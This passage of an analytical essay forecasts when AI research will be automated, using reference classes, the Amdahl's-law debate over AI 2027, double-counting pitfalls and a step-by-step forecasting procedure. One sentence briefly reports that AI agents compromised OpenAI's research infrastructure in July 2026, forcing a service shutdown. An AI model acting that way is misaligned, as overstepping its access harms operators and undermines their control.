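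The right correction for OpenAI's dates is unclear. NASA's commitments include reserve, and OpenAI has not said whether its target does, so its delay could be larger than NASA's. Altman also presented the dates as ambitions. The post in *Bluesky Thread* calls them "internal goals" and adds, "We may totally fail at this goal." Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that Altman had called the intern goal only "plausible." On the other hand, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tied the roadmap to the continued scaling of deep learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. If the company set its date partly by extrapolating a trend, the target is less optimistic than planners' targets usually are.

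A forecaster who extends a trend does not have to imagine the steps. Past delays have already affected the trend's slope. If an AI system's abilities doubled every six months for four years, they did so despite the failed training runs and software bugs of those years. Extending the line assumes that such failures will continue at about the same rate, so adding 22 percent for unexpected problems would count them twice.

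Trend forecasts still go wrong, but in both directions. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too slow, while AI 2027, which assumed the trend would speed up, was too fast. Their own past errors are therefore a better basis for correcting them than NASA's. Lifland and Kokotajlo made such a correction to AI 2027, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, their later estimate, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

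Trend forecasts still contain some guesses that resemble planning, because someone must decide how far the trend has to go. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered one such requirement for an automated coder, from succeeding 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years to succeeding as often at tasks that take one year. Kokotajlo was impressed by a new model, but neither number came from a measured trend. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling in task length, this change alone moved the forecast date about six months earlier.

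Forecasters also have to choose whether to extend the trend in benchmark results or the trend in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that the same models could do at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 20 months if task length doubles every four months. If task lengths in real work grow as fast as the benchmark-based estimates, they will stay about 20 months behind, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

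These figures may exaggerate the gap, for two reasons that Naam discusses. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and the comparison leaves out Anthropic, which might be well ahead. But even a much smaller gap would delay automation by several months, and correcting for planners' optimism would not reveal it.

### Counting AI's help twice

Some forecasts already include the effect of AI on research, so shortening them again for the same reason is a mistake. Suppose the remaining research would take six years at today's speed, and each year's worth of progress raises the speed by half of today's level. The completion-time formula, with r = 0.5, gives

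T = ln(1 + 0.5 × 6)/0.5 = 2.8 years

By the end, research is going four times as fast as it is today. The 2.8-year estimate already includes this speed-up and would be six years without it. Dividing 2.8 years by four would count the speed-up twice and wrongly predict success in about eight months.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast three to five years later in December 2025, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups. Counting such speed-ups twice could therefore make a forecast date years earlier.

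Extending recent progress in a straight line requires more care, because that progress already includes some of AI's help. Lifland and colleagues distinguish this method from their full model, which also includes the effect of further automation. Suppose a straight line puts the goal 12 months away, at a pace that AI has already doubled. Halving the 12 months because "AI doubles progress" would count the same doubling twice, but a forecast can still allow for a further increase in pace. If the pace is on course to rise steadily from two to three times the historical rate over those 12 months, the goal is about ten months away.

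Forecasters can also count the same delay twice. Progress at 75 percent of AI 2027's pace is a reason to adjust the dates in AI 2027. Applying the same adjustment to the newer model would partly repeat a correction already attempted in that model.

### Newman's argument from Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, by the software engineer Steve Newman (April 2025), examines how the AI 2027 scenario gets from an AI that can do any coding task to superintelligence. The scenario's forecasters first estimated how long each stage would take human researchers without AI tools or additional computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work once each milestone was reached. The last column below divides the first estimate by the second.

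| Stage | Time without AI | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5-fold | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250-fold | 5 months |

At the speeds in the table, 117 years of research would take 22 months. In AI 2027, it takes only about a year, because the speed also rises within each stage.

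Newman objected that such speed-ups require nearly every part of the work to go faster. If 1 percent of the last stage stayed at human speed, that part alone would take 11 months, more than twice the five months in the table. AI 2027 assumes that the speed-up eventually reaches 2,000-fold, which is possible only if less than 0.05 percent of the work stays at its old pace. AI research includes designing and running experiments, but also collecting and cleaning data, managing training runs and testing models for safety. Newman expected some of these activities to be much harder to automate than others.

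AI 2027 anticipated part of this objection. Suppose people spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI cannot speed up that half. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup to a factor of two. But if AI also chooses experiments that are three times as useful, total progress can be up to six times as fast. Newman accepted that this would work if progress depended on just two factors, but thought real research had too many parts for one to compensate for all the others. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late.

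Ryan Greenblatt answered with a comparison to pure mathematics. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, mathematics would presumably advance more than 1,000 times as fast. No task would hold the copies back, because they could do everything human mathematicians do. The same applies to a superhuman AI researcher, which by definition is better than the best people at every part of the job.

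Newman had understood "AI researcher" to mean a narrower job, and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after that milestone. But Newman also concluded that the milestone might take longer to reach, since AI would first have to master the tasks that had looked like bottlenecks. The broad definition moves those slow tasks to an earlier stage, when AI has sped up research much less.

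The two sides also disagreed about what happens if AI is no better than people at a few tasks. Newman supposed that 10 of 200 activities, making up 1 percent of the work, got little benefit from AI, which would limit the overall speed-up to about 100 times. The other side replied that an AI running at 30 times human speed would do even those tasks 30 times as fast, raising the limit to 3,000 times. That argument holds for thinking and writing code, but an experiment that needs a week of computation still takes a week.

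Greenblatt agreed that computing power could be an important bottleneck. If progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor, as Cotra later assumed, a 25-fold speed-up with the same computing power for experiments requires 625 times as much labor. Greenblatt thought AI might get around this by choosing and running experiments far better, which could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation from the differences between human researchers, and nobody has tested it.

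Newman suggested watching how widely AI speeds up the different activities in AI research. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, with AI helping with more tasks but making little difference to decisions about what to study. OpenAI reported that agents' output had grown in every category of research activity between January and August. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But planning remained a tiny part of what agents did, and success rates in OpenAI's November data still varied widely by type of task.

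### Hofstadter's law and the partial concession

Newman also cited Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that work always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Newman thought that breaking a project as complex as superintelligence into a few milestones and guessing how long each would take was likely to miss many difficulties.

One AI 2027 author partly agreed, calling Hofstadter's law essentially the planning fallacy and accepting that the forecast probably needs a correction to the extent that it was made by something like planning. The author had not yet decided to what extent it was.

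Other respondents argued against the correction. Greenblatt argued that unforeseen difficulties would lengthen human and AI research by the same proportion, so the speed-up would not change, although the estimates of 19 and 95 years might still be too short. Another AI 2027 author noted that their own median for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so adding time for Hofstadter's law would have made the earlier forecast even worse. Newman accepted this as evidence against the law but suggested that recent progress had also shown how much work remained.

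Correcting for historical schedule growth makes sense for the parts of a forecast that someone guessed, and those parts can be corrected separately. Suppose a forecaster extends a measured trend for 12 months, then adds a guess of 24 months for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Schedule growth of 22 to 56 percent on the 24 months would add about 5 to 13 months. Applying it to all 36 months would add about 8 to 20, but that would also correct the 12 months based on measured progress.

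### What kind of goal automated AI research is

The choice between the genome, NASA and ignition ratios depends on which of the three kinds of goal AI research most resembles.

Automated AI research resembles a known quantity of work in that much of it consists of separate tasks. Agents can write code, monitor training runs and analyze results in parallel, and researchers can measure the share of tasks that agents complete. A failed agent rarely stops the others. The genome project and the Fermat proof involved this kind of work, and a better method brought each to an early finish.

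However, the list of tasks is not fixed, and some tasks matter more than others. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step, from designing an improvement to including it in the main training run, can hold up the whole process. The hardest tasks to automate could need a different method, as the last 8 percent of the genome did.

The case for treating AI research as a facility rests on computing power. Altman wrote that the research intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs," the chips that train and run AI models. The Decoder reported that by October 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure with a capacity of roughly 30 gigawatts. If the automated researcher needs much of that capacity, late construction will delay it, and the NASA ratios will be more relevant.

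Still, a half-built network of data centers is more useful than a half-built telescope, because OpenAI can use each data center as it opens. But the loss of one component can disrupt AI research, much as it can stop a scientific facility. On July 20, 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers put about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other uses. ITER's builders cannot make a comparable switch when a part is missing.

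Slow experiments are harder to work around. The largest training runs take three months or more each, so OpenAI has time for at most five in a row in the roughly 16 months from early December 2026 to the end of March 2028. That limits progress only if each new model has to finish training before it can help design the next. Researchers can test many ideas on smaller models in days, and can also improve a model after its main training run.

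Nobody has yet automated AI research, so its difficulty is also unknown. In August 2025 Greenblatt thought that full automation before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to push progress above the existing trend. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which weakens that argument but doesn't show how much work remains. Scientists at Livermore also had good intermediate results, but then needed more than another decade to reach ignition. Success on tasks that take a person a day may be a similarly poor guide to whether AI can choose a good research program.

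The best comparison depends on what counts as finished. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, so people could keep doing the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The remaining work is mostly divisible, so a date near the target is plausible. A superhuman AI researcher must work without people, so its date also depends on the hardest tasks. The genome project's two ratios give a rough idea of how much the definition could change the date. Multiplying the 29 months by 0.83, the ratio for the sequence announced in 2003, gives November 2027. Multiplying by 2.2, the ratio for every base, gives February 2031.

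### When the method is also the product

AI research differs from all the earlier programs in that its product is also a tool for doing the research. A better AI model can help researchers build its successor. In DNA sequencing, better machines read more DNA, but the DNA did not help engineers build better machines.

This feedback makes the date more sensitive to how much progress speeds up research, which nobody has measured well. In the earlier example with six years of work, each year's worth of progress raised research speed by half of today's level, and the program took 2.8 years. If the effect is half as strong, the program takes 3.7 years, and if it is twice as strong, 1.9 years. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. That favors a stronger effect for now, but a limit could appear later, as repetitive DNA did in the genome project.

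Feedback can also spread a delay, because when a model is late, researchers get their next tool late too. The genome laboratories had some protection from this because equipment makers kept improving the machines whether or not the sequencing was on schedule.

Automated AI research could be delayed by its own success, which did not happen to any of the earlier programs. Developers might stop because their systems were becoming capable faster than they could make them safe. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear that work on aligning AI's goals with human intentions will not keep up. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. That was less than 2 percent of the 29-month plan, but a longer pause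 could matter more than any technical delay.

### Who decides that the goal has been met

NASA has outside auditors, and anyone can tell whether a telescope has launched, but OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as an automated researcher. In October 2025 Altman said the company would build one and "define what that means." The Decoder described the goal at the time as a fully autonomous system that could run independent projects. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing a system that works under human supervision. The Decoder's description is a journalist's summary, so the company may not have changed its goal, but the supervised version would be easier to meet.

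A company's incentives depend on what follows from announcing a milestone. OpenAI gains publicity by meeting a target on time. Anthropic has the opposite incentive with its safety thresholds, since crossing one is a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

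A similar difference arose in November. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. The measurements leave room for disagreement, so neither case shows that Anthropic misjudged on purpose. But a company could announce a milestone before or after reaching it, so a forecast of the announcement can differ from a forecast of the milestone itself.

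Outside assessors help, though they depend on the company for access. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell how much of the assessment they are unable to check. That is better than having only the company's word, but it gives them much less information than GAO's published tables.

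### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can use the historical record without letting one convenient case decide the answer:

1. Define the event before looking at any dates. The definition should say whether people may still supervise or choose projects, what test the system has to pass, and who will judge it.
2. Find out how the published date was produced. A target may need a correction for optimism. A trend forecast needs one based on its own past errors. If a model already includes AI's effect on research, leave that effect alone.
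3. For a target, keep the original start date and deadline even if the company later replaces them. Choose several reference classes before calculating, and include programs that their sponsors canceled.
4. For a trend, compare the measure with success on real research tasks. Where the two differ, estimate how long the real tasks will take to catch up.
5. Divide the remaining work into tasks that agents can do in parallel, work that must wait for computing power or long training runs, and problems that nobody knows how to solve. The last part to finish sets the date, so speeding up the first may not bring it forward.
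6. Give weights to the reference classes and see how much the result depends on them. For OpenAI's target, suppose a forecaster gives the genome ratio a weight of 30 percent, each NASA average 25 percent and the longer ignition ratio 20 percent. The median date is then October 2028, with an 80 percent chance of success by August 2029. Raising the weight on ignition to 40 percent and giving the other three 20 percent each moves the median to August 2029 and the 80 percent date to April 2034. The real uncertainty is wider, because each class contributes only a single ratio here.
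7. Estimate the chance of a deliberate slowdown separately. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial one. If a forecaster puts the chance of success by a given date at 60 percent without a slowdown, and sees a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, the overall chance is 45 percent.
8. Publish the forecast with the evidence that would change it, such as agents' success rate on tasks lasting several days or the share of those tasks in which people have to step in. Keep the old versions when the date moves, so that the next correction can use the forecaster's own errors.
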